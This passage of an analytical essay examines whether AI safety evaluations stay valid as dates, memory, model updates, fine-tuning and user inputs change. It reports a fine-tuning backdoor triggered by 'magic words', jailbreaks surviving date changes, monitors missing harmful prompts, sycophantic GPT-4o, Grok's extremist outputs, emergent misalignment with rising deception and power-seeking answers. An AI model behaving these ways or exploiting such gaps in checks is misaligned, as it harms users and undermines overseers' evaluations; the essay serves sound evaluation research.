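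In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real histories from 38 students who had each used a chatbot for two weeks. Adding a memory profile of the user made personal advice more agreeable in three of five models, with increases of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. All the conversations had been with GPT 4.1 Mini, so the other models were tested on another model's histories.

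There is less evidence from deployed products. After withdrawing an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Weights that keep learning

If a model's weights change during use, they are part of the state s, and the training procedure is part of the rule f. So a model that learns from every conversation can still be time-invariant if its training procedure stays the same, even though its answers could change every week. Evaluators couldn't restore the June state by opening a new account, because all users would share the updated weights.

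Shao and colleagues studied this in the laboratory, with models that wrote their own coding problems and trained on them. They tested the models' responses to harmful requests every 10 steps during 200 steps of training, and safety declined gradually. For one model, further safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

ChatGPT has also learned from its users, but through an update. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company's April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably contributed to the model's sycophancy. The feedback affected users when OpenAI released the new version, unlike in a system whose weights change after each conversation. Neither source measures how such a system would behave over several months of deployment.

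### The clock as an input

Many models receive the current date in a hidden part of the prompt, so an evaluator who repeats a June request in December may be giving the model a different input. Even if the evaluator removes the date, the model may be able to infer it from search results, file timestamps or a user's mention of recent news.

We can try to preserve time-invariance by treating the current time as part of the input. Glossary of Electronics Engineering's *Time-invariant system* (2021) counts a system as time-invariant if it depends on time only indirectly, for example through its input. This is why y(t) = t·x(t) passed the shift test once we counted the factor t as a second input.

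The same works for any system T, including one with memory. Add a second input c, a clock that reads c(t) = t when it is right and c(t) = t − a when it is slow by an amount a. Let A be a delay of a, and let A⁻¹ undo it. Define the enlarged system as

T′(x, c) = A T A⁻¹ x

In words, move the input earlier by a, run T, and move the output later by a. If the clock is right, a is zero and T′ gives the same output as T. Delaying both inputs by τ makes the clock slow by a + τ, which replaces A with DA:

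T′(Dx, Dc) = DA T A⁻¹D⁻¹ Dx = D(A T A⁻¹ x) = D T′(x, c)

Adding the clock as an input makes the system meet the definition of time-invariance, but it doesn't justify the prediction. Every system passes the test once the clock is added, so passing gives no information about any particular system. The equation also delays the clock along with the other inputs, so the model receives June's requests in December with a clock that still shows June. Real users' requests arrive with the December date, and time-invariance doesn't cover that combination. In the hospital's inference, premise 4 (time-invariance) now holds, but premise 3 (stationary inputs) fails because the clock keeps advancing.

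The enlarged system is still useful if the tester can set the clock. If a model learns the date only from its prompt, an evaluator can put a December date in the prompt in June and see how the model responds, whereas no one can test in June how an ageing amplifier will behave in December.

For some questions, a good system *should* fail the original shift test. The right answer to "Can I take another tablet now?" depends on how long ago the patient took the last one. *Before You Continue* (2026) reports that models often calculate the elapsed time correctly but don't apply the relevant safety rule when giving advice. Stating the timing explicitly solved only part of the problem.

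### How much does the date matter?

Users once suspected that ChatGPT gave shorter answers in December because people slow down before the holidays. Willison describes a test by Rob Lynch, who gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The December answers were about 5% shorter, with a very small p-value. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo objected that the lengths weren't normally distributed, used a different statistical test and found no significant difference. His objection matters less with samples this large, so it doesn't settle the question.

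Newer experiments show that the date does affect answers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models with the date set to each day of 2024 and changed nothing else. Between the worst and best dates, accuracy differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on school mathematics. Accuracy followed no consistent pattern over the year, and one model's good dates predicted another's no better than chance. In the one model where the researchers compared the two, rewording the system prompt had about as much effect as changing the date.

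Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, differed by 2.11 points between the best and worst of 366 dates, but an evaluator would usually see a smaller difference. The published variation is 0.78% of an average accuracy of about 67%, which implies that two randomly chosen dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models on four benchmarks, with stated dates chosen at random from 2024 to 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong. The switches mostly cancelled out, so the median difference in accuracy was only 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day was enough to switch 4.3% of the answers. This differs from y(t) = t·x(t), where the error grows in proportion to the delay. As far as the stated date is concerned, a six-month-old average may be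 almost as good a guide as yesterday's, but a list of the questions a model fails is unreliable even the next day.

The date's effect on safety depends on the measure. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with one date. With eight other plausible dates, 68% to 85% still worked. Because the researchers started only with jailbreaks that had worked, they couldn't count those that failed with the first date but would have worked with another, so the drop doesn't show that the other dates were safer. They found no significant change in how often models refused harmless requests. However, a monitor trained on the model's internal activity at one date missed 2.4% of harmful prompts at that date, and 3.7% to 4.4% at the plausible dates that affected the model's outputs most.

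There is also some evidence from a commercial model, GPT-5.1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested it for a week in December 2025, and its accuracy on difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. But OpenAI added the date on its own servers, so the researchers couldn't test different dates on the same day, and some other change between days could have caused the variation.

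These effects are all accidental, but developers can produce stronger ones by deliberately training a model to behave differently after a particular date.

### Resetting the state and setting the date

If the provider allows it, a tester can save a copy of the June memory and control the date in the prompt. Four runs in December would then separate the possible causes of a change:

| Run | Memory | Stated date | Use |
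|---|---|---|---|
| A | As in June | June | Compare with the June result to detect changes elsewhere in the system |
| B | Six months old | June | Compare with A to find the effect of memory |
| C | As in June | December | Compare with A to find the effect of the date |
| D | Six months old | December | Estimate what long-standing patients receive |

Run A is the shift test. The tester should turn off memory saving during all four runs, or restore the memory after each request, so that earlier test requests don't affect later ones. Each comparison also needs a large sample if harmful responses are rare.

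Run D needs many old accounts, because one account's memory records only what happened to that patient. It also makes sense to test accounts of several ages, because Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent changed so suddenly. A developer with no old accounts can build some by replaying simulated conversations, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, although simulated patients may not say the things that cause trouble.

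Zahran and colleagues examined eleven evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default. They recommend fixing, recording and reporting it, which makes a result reproducible. But a test with a fixed June date doesn't show how the model will respond to a December one. To predict later behaviour, the evaluators could repeat the June test with several future dates and report how much the harm rate varies. They should also update any dates in the requests, because a mismatch could change the correct answer or help the model to recognise a test.

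The hospital may not be able to set the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Qwen3 for the date through OpenRouter, with no system prompt or internet access. The model gave one, which suggests the provider had inserted it. The hospital could ask its chatbot the same question. If the chatbot answers correctly and the hospital can't change the date it is given, the hospital can repeat the test on several days to see how much the results vary, but it can't try a December date before December.

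## Do evaluation results survive updates and fine-tuning?

When a provider updates a model, it replaces one system, T₀, with another, T₁. Both can be time-invariant. T₀ would have answered the June requests the same way in December if the provider had kept it running, and T₁ will answer them next June as it does now. But T₁ can still answer the same request differently from T₀. If the evaluators tested T₀ and the hospital's patients use T₁, the hospital needs a reason other than time-invariance to expect a harm rate of 0.4%.

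### A limit on how much the rate can change

The old result would carry over, at least roughly, if someone could show that the two versions respond almost alike. Total variation distance, which Chauvin and colleagues used to compare first tokens, also works for whole responses. For a given prompt, let P(y) be the old version's probability of giving response y, and Q(y) the new version's. The distance is

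δ = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all possible responses y

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The old version refuses 90% of the time, gives a safe answer 8% of the time and gives a harmful one 2% of the time. For the new version, the figures are 85%, 12% and 3%. The probabilities differ by 5, 4 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 10, and δ is half of that, or 5%.

The rate of any behaviour on this prompt can differ between the versions by at most δ. Since probabilities add up to 1, the responses that became more likely gained as much probability as the others lost, and this amount is δ. A behaviour is a set of responses, such as all the harmful ones, so its probability can't rise or fall by more than δ. Here the harm rate rose by 1 point, within the limit of 5. Over many prompts, the overall rate can change by at most the average δ, weighted by how often users send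 each prompt. This limits the system term in the earlier formula but not the mix term.

To be sure that an update hadn't doubled its 0.4% harm rate, the hospital would need an average δ of at most 0.4%. Few updates are likely to meet this standard, because δ also counts harmless changes. If the new version words every response differently, δ is 100% and the bound is useless, even if the harm rate is the same. If we sort the responses into harmful and harmless before comparing them, δ becomes the change in the harm rate on that prompt, and measuring it requires evaluating the new version.

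A developer with both sets of weights can estimate δ for a prompt without judging any responses. It samples responses from the old version, calculates each one's probability under the old version, P(y), and the new version, Q(y), and averages max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)). Estimating δ is much harder for an outsider who sees only text, because two long responses rarely match exactly even when they come from the same model.

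An evaluation result covers only the prompts that someone chose to test. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests unless three "magic words" followed them. On 330 harmful instructions without the magic words, the original model's answers received the worst harmfulness score 1.8% of the time, and the backdoored model's 4.2%. With the words added, the backdoored model's rate was 63.3%.

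Most updates don't contain planted backdoors, but a small change in the weights can still produce a large δ on some prompts. At a border input, where two tokens are almost tied, a tiny weight difference can change which token the model picks at temperature 0 and raise δ from 0 to 100%.

The bound also weakens as responses get longer. Suppose that the two versions' next-token probabilities never differ by a total variation distance of more than ε, whatever text came before. We can pair their random draws so that they choose the same token with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. All n tokens then match with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

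δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this limit is 9.5% for a response of 100 tokens, 39% for 500 tokens and 86% for 2,000. These are worst cases, and the real difference may be much smaller. But for an agent that writes thousands of tokens over a long task, the limit approaches 100% and so guarantees almost nothing.

Differences can also add up over successive updates, since the distance between the first and last versions can be as large as the sum of the distances between consecutive versions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If δ were 2% for each of five updates, a harm rate of 0.4% could rise to 10.4% without violating the bound.

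### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of two announced versions is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They sent the same questions to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Some news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

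All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a similar test on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither was really checking for divisors. On this view, fine-tuning had changed GPT-4's behaviour, but the original results were not evidence that the model had lost an ability.

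Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. If GPT-4's March score on primes was the same as in the first version, we can work out its scores on composites from the published totals:

| Numbers tested | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites only (calculated) | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Half of each | 84.0% | 51.1% |

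An evaluator who had tested only composites would have reported a large improvement. The March score of 70.4% also fits the model mostly guessing, because about 67% of composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range Chen and colleagues used, are divisible by 2 or 5, and they found that the March version could recognise such numbers. The critics' test left out every number with a factor below 30, so it contained no easy composites.

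The March test measured GPT-4's behaviour, so whether the model later lost an ability or just stopped using it matters little for reusing the result. Asking the March version to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 points. The June version did not follow this instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. A developer who had built a product around the March prompt would have lost the benefit, even if a different prompt could have restored it.

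The update also improved some results. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March but only 5 in June, and with a popular jailbreak added, the number fell from 78 to 31. Reusing the March safety result would have overestimated the risk. For programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests as written fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version added text around its code. With this text removed, the share was 70% in June, up from 52% in March. Whether the update improved GPT-4's programming therefore depends on whether the user's software can remove the added text.

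On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. The share of changed answers limits the change in accuracy, just as δ does. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% from wrong to right. As with changes to the stated date, the average was more stable than the individual answers.

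A model can also perform about as well on separate tasks after an update but get worse at combining them. GPT-4's success rate on three simple text-editing instructions changed by no more than 4 points between March and June. When Chen and colleagues gave it a single request to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, its success rate fell by 24 points over the same period.

### A GPT-4o update that passed its tests

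OpenAI evaluated the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before releasing it, and most of the results were good, according to its account of what went wrong. Automated tests of capability and behaviour generally looked fine. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

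None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Its researchers had discussed the risk for some time, but the company hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over this impression and released the update.

The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many conversations.

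OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial separately. They included the new training signal from users' ratings and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately was not enough, much as testing GPT-4 on two editing instructions separately would not have shown that it couldn't follow them together.

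If the hospital had relied on an earlier evaluation of GPT-4o, repeating the same tests on the new version might not have helped. A test of harmful medical instructions can give the same result before and after an update that makes the model more willing to agree with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. The hospital also might not have known to retest, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and so didn't announce it proactively. OpenAI has since promised to communicate even subtle updates, add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

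### New instructions for Grok

A provider can also change a system's behaviour by changing the instructions given to the model. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to its system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes a case from that February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee's change to the prompt.

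A more serious failure followed in July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a July 7 update to code that feeds into Grok brought back outdated instructions. These included instructions to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, reply like a human and not be afraid to offend "politically correct" people. Grok then produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company ran experiments to find which lines of the instructions had caused the behaviour, then removed the outdated code.

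xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. If that is right, a safety evaluation of the weights was as accurate on July 8 as it had been on July 6, but it was a poor guide to what Grok would post. Even a test of the whole product could have missed much of the problem if it used only neutral posts, because one effect of the instructions was to make Grok reinforce extremist views already present in a thread.

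After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. The published prompts are useful to anyone relying on an old evaluation, but they may not have revealed the July change, because the outdated instructions came in through a code update.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Customers can also change a model. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on several thousand good answers written by its nurses. Because none of the examples is harmful, it might seem reasonable to keep relying on the developer's safety evaluation.

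Qi and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of responses to 330 harmful instructions before and after one pass through each dataset. The share of responses with the worst score rose in every case.

Later experiments found even larger increases in compliance with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used just 100 benign examples to fine-tune models that had refused nearly all such requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for three models that accept speech, but its recordings were chosen with a proximity filter, so a random sample might have produced smaller increases.

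| Source | Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat with an image encoder | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |
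| Guo and colleagues | Several model families | 100 benign examples | Near 0% | Up to 85.7% |
| *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* | Three audio models | Selected benign audio | Under 10% | Up to 87.1% |

The last two rows report worst cases, so they don't show what a typical customer should expect. The sources also use different tests of harmfulness. But Qi and colleagues' figures are not worst cases, and even the smallest increase they report raised the rate from 0.6% to 12.1%.

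Guo and colleagues suggest how fine-tuning on so few examples can weaken a model's refusals. In their account, safety training mostly teaches a model to connect its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts this connection in the last layers. To test this, they decoded the model's activity at each layer into token scores. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. When they copied activity between the original and fine-tuned models, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused.

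This would also explain why a test of ability can miss the damage. In the same experiments, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. A hospital that retested its fine-tuned chatbot's medical knowledge but not its refusals could conclude that little had changed.

It's hard to avoid the problem by choosing the fine-tuning examples carefully. Some researchers had blamed a few unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training. But Guo and colleagues found that high-conflict examples, low-conflict examples and random ones all weakened refusals by similar amounts. Screening the training data is therefore no substitute for testing the fine-tuned model. Qi and colleagues likewise conclude that moderation alone may be insufficient.

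### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected after seeing the results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can produce the effect too.

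Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 code examples. They then asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening and shooting the person after training on insecure code. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both random seeds tested.

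The other ten models may not have kept their original safety scores. Schreiber and Goldstein compared training on insecure code with training on secure code, and secure code also lowered the scores somewhat. This comparison isolates the effect of the insecure examples, but someone reusing an old evaluation needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

The gap also varied with the random seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 points with the other, which was highly significant. A safety result for one fine-tuned copy of a model therefore may not apply to a second copy fine-tuned on the same data.

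Medical data had a stronger effect than code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly more misaligned. The hospital would use good advice, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but mistakes in its training data could also affect the model's answers to other questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misaligned responses to 168 prompts from outside the training topic. The rates were 26.8% after medical fine-tuning, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

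Scoring well before fine-tuning seems to give a model little protection against scoring badly afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose early training data presented AI differently. Some were much less misaligned than others at first, but after fine-tuning on data designed to cause emergent misalignment, none was consistently better than the others. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial scores tended to drop further, although this could partly reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

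Studies differ on whether the effects grow with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger effects in larger models, mainly because of those with more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets. It also reports that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in particular behaviours, and that deception increased most consistently.

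### When safety scores hold or recover

Stopping fine-tuning early can sometimes prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last one without significant extra misalignment. In five of the seven runs that had produced emergent misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But when the training data was reckless medical advice, no model learned 90% of the task before becoming misaligned, probably because the training examples were so close to what the safety test measured.

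Early stopping doesn't let the hospital skip the evaluation, because someone has to test the saved copies to know when to stop.

Adding examples of refusals helps too. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. This was still well above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples gave no further improvement. Guo and colleagues had more success repairing models after fine-tuning, and found that a few safety examples could restore refusals. Even starting each response with a fixed refusal-style phrase reduced successful attacks by 50%, without changing the weights. They also found that fine-tuning with LoRA limited the damage from small datasets, but less so from larger ones.

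Some apparent recoveries may not last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but it traces most of this effect to differences in the length of the training responses. With these differences removed, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), benign training after harmful training brought only a partial recovery.

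A repaired model can also pass the original test but still fail on other prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews work on three repair methods that made misaligned behaviour less common, but the behaviour still appeared in response to certain triggers, some of which were harmless prompts. If the hospital repairs its chatbot, it should test the chatbot on new prompts as well as those that revealed the problem.

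Measurements taken before fine-tuning can still be useful if someone has studied how they relate to behaviour afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning and used it to predict alignment scores on those prompts afterwards. A developer might use such predictions to decide which prompts to retest first. But the developer would have to fine-tune and evaluate some models to learn the relationship, then check that it held for the customer's data.

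## What if users send different inputs from those in the evaluation?

Suppose the hospital's provider changes nothing between June and December, but patients start asking different things. The overall harm rate from June may then be wrong for December, even though the chatbot is time-invariant. But the hospital can often use the June results to recalculate the rate for the new requests without testing the model again.

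### Reweighting the old results

The hospital needs the June harm rate for each type of request (b₀) and each type's share of December requests (q₁). If the system responds to each type as it did in June, the December rate is

R₁ = Σ q₁b₀, summed over request types

In the two-type example, this gives the 1.9% we found earlier for a move from a 90/10 mix to a 60/40 mix. We can get the same answer by weighting each June test result by q₁/q₀, so a routine question counts 0.67 times and a medication question 4 times.

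The hospital can estimate q₁ by sorting a sample of December requests into types, which is much easier than judging whether the responses are harmful. If it sorts 500 requests and 40% are about medication, that share has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. This adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the standard error of the harm rate.

The June harm rates are a bigger source of error. If the evaluators sent 1,000 requests in the June mix, only 100 were about medication, and the result for those 100 gets four times the weight in December. The 95% margin of error grows from about 0.6 points on the June rate to about 1.6 points on the December rate. If the evaluators had sent 500 requests of each type, the December margin would be about 0.8 points. Evaluators who expect others to reuse their results should therefore give the less common types a larger share of the test than they have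 of current traffic. They should also publish the result for each type, because a single overall figure like the hospital's 0.4% can't be reweighted.

Reweighting requires that the evaluators tested every type of request that users now send. It also requires that, within each type, easy and hard requests occur in the same proportions as in the test.

Suppose that 75% of the medication questions in June were simple, with a harm rate of 1%, and the rest were about children's doses, with a harm rate of 13%, for an average of 4%. If half of December's medication questions are about children's doses, the harm rate for medication rises to 7% and the overall rate to 3.1%, but reweighting still predicts 1.9%. Treating children's doses as a separate type would fix this, but only 25 of the 1,000 test requests would be of that type, too few for a useful estimate.

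### A type of request that nobody tested

Now suppose 5% of December's requests are in Polish, and the evaluators tested only English. Time-invariance doesn't help with these requests, because there are no June results for Polish. Their harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

| Type | Share in December | June harm rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, in English | 55% | 0.5% | 0.275 points |
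| Medication, in English | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| Polish | 5% | Unknown | 0 to 5 points |
| All | 100% | – | 1.875% to 6.875% |

The interval is five percentage points wide. In general, its width equals the untested share of traffic, so a larger English test would not narrow it. Nobody expects every answer in Polish to be harmful, and the hospital might reasonably assume that the Polish rates are close to the English ones. But that is a separate assumption about the model, and the June evaluation provides no evidence for it.

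A small new test would narrow the interval a lot. If the hospital sent 300 Polish requests and got no harmful responses, it could be 95% confident that the rate for Polish was below about 1%. Polish requests would then add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. As long as the system hasn't changed, the hospital needs to test only the new type of request.

The hospital also has to notice the new type of request. If its staff sort every request into "routine" or "medication", they will put Polish requests in one of these categories and the interval will be narrower than it should be. A category for requests that fit neither would help.

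### How much real use has changed

General-purpose chatbots have seen large changes in their input mix. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied messages from consumer accounts, using automated classifiers so that no researcher had to read them. These are the shares of messages they found:

| Messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to work | 53% | 73% |
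| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |

The first row overlaps with the others, since a message about writing may or may not be for work. The combined share of writing and technical help fell by 19 percentage points in a year. Such a shift can change the overall harm rate by at most the share of traffic that moves, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest harm rates of any message type. If those rates range from 0.5% to 4%, moving 19% of traffic from the safest type to the riskiest would add 0.67 percentage points, which is more than the hospital's entire 0.4%.

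Technical help may have fallen partly because programmers moved to other products, such as coding agents. If so, their leaving changed ChatGPT's mix of inputs.

People can also change how they ask. The September 2025 Anthropic Economic Index, a report on Claude usage, found that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months, while the share of educational tasks rose from 9.3% to 12.4%. A hospital that sorted requests only by topic would miss the increase in delegation, even though a model might well be less safe when nobody checks its intermediate steps.

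In the January 2026 report, the broader category of conversations in which users mainly delegate work had fallen from 49% in August 2025 to 45% in November, so forecasting December's mix by extending the earlier trend would be risky. The mix also depends on how people reach the model. About 77% of business use through Anthropic's API followed a delegating pattern, compared with about half of conversations in its own app. These figures can't replace a count of what the hospital's own patients ask.

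### Rare failures at larger volumes

More use produces more failures, even if the mix of inputs and the harm rate stay constant. ChatGPT's consumer traffic grew from about 450 million messages a day in June 2024 to about 2.6 billion a year later. Suppose the model fails independently on each request with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The hospital's 1,000 test requests would then have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. In a year with 500,000 requests, the chance of at least one failure would be over 99%, and we would expect about five.

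In reality p varies from request to request, and the few riskiest requests may account for most of the danger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a request's p its elicitation probability. They use the probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test request. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of getting a harmful response.
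2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If the straight line continues, it halves again with each further factor of ten in rarity, which gives 10⁻² for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests, each sent once, would almost certainly produce no harmful responses, but a deployment with 100,000 requests would probably include one that produces a harmful response about a tenth of the time.

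Jones and colleagues tried this with model-written requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

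Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence of instructions. This takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

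The method also worked on ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in business, medicine and other fields, and measured how often each one led a model to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that would increase its own power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. This test is closer to the hospital's situation, since the hospital writes its own system prompt. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and the model might behave differently in open conversation.

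These forecasts all assume that the test requests and the later requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that a developer can partly meet this assumption by testing on data from a small trial release, but that this doesn't account for changes over time. The method therefore predicts only the effect of more requests of the same kind. Like any other old result, it also requires the system to stay the same. It is least reliable against attackers, who can change their requests after seeing what the model refuses.

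### When answers change later questions

The model's own answers can also change what people send. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this effect for systems that make predictions about people. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The researchers write the distribution of the data as D(θ), where θ is the model in use, and measure each model's performance on the data that arises from its use. Data from before the model's release comes from a different distribution, even if nothing else changes.

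"Performative Prediction" proves that a model repeatedly retrained on the latest data will settle if the data changes only slightly in response to the model and the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved. In particular, the error must be strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point), which is not true of language-model training. Developers can still retrain language models this way, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the models will settle.

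Suppose, for example, that the evaluators took their June test requests from the hospital's old telephone advice line, where 90 of every 100 questions were routine and 10 were about medication. Suppose also that a fraction u of the chatbot's medication answers are unclear, and that each unclear answer prompts one more medication question. The follow-up answers can be unclear too, so the 10 original questions become 10/(1 − u) medication questions in total.

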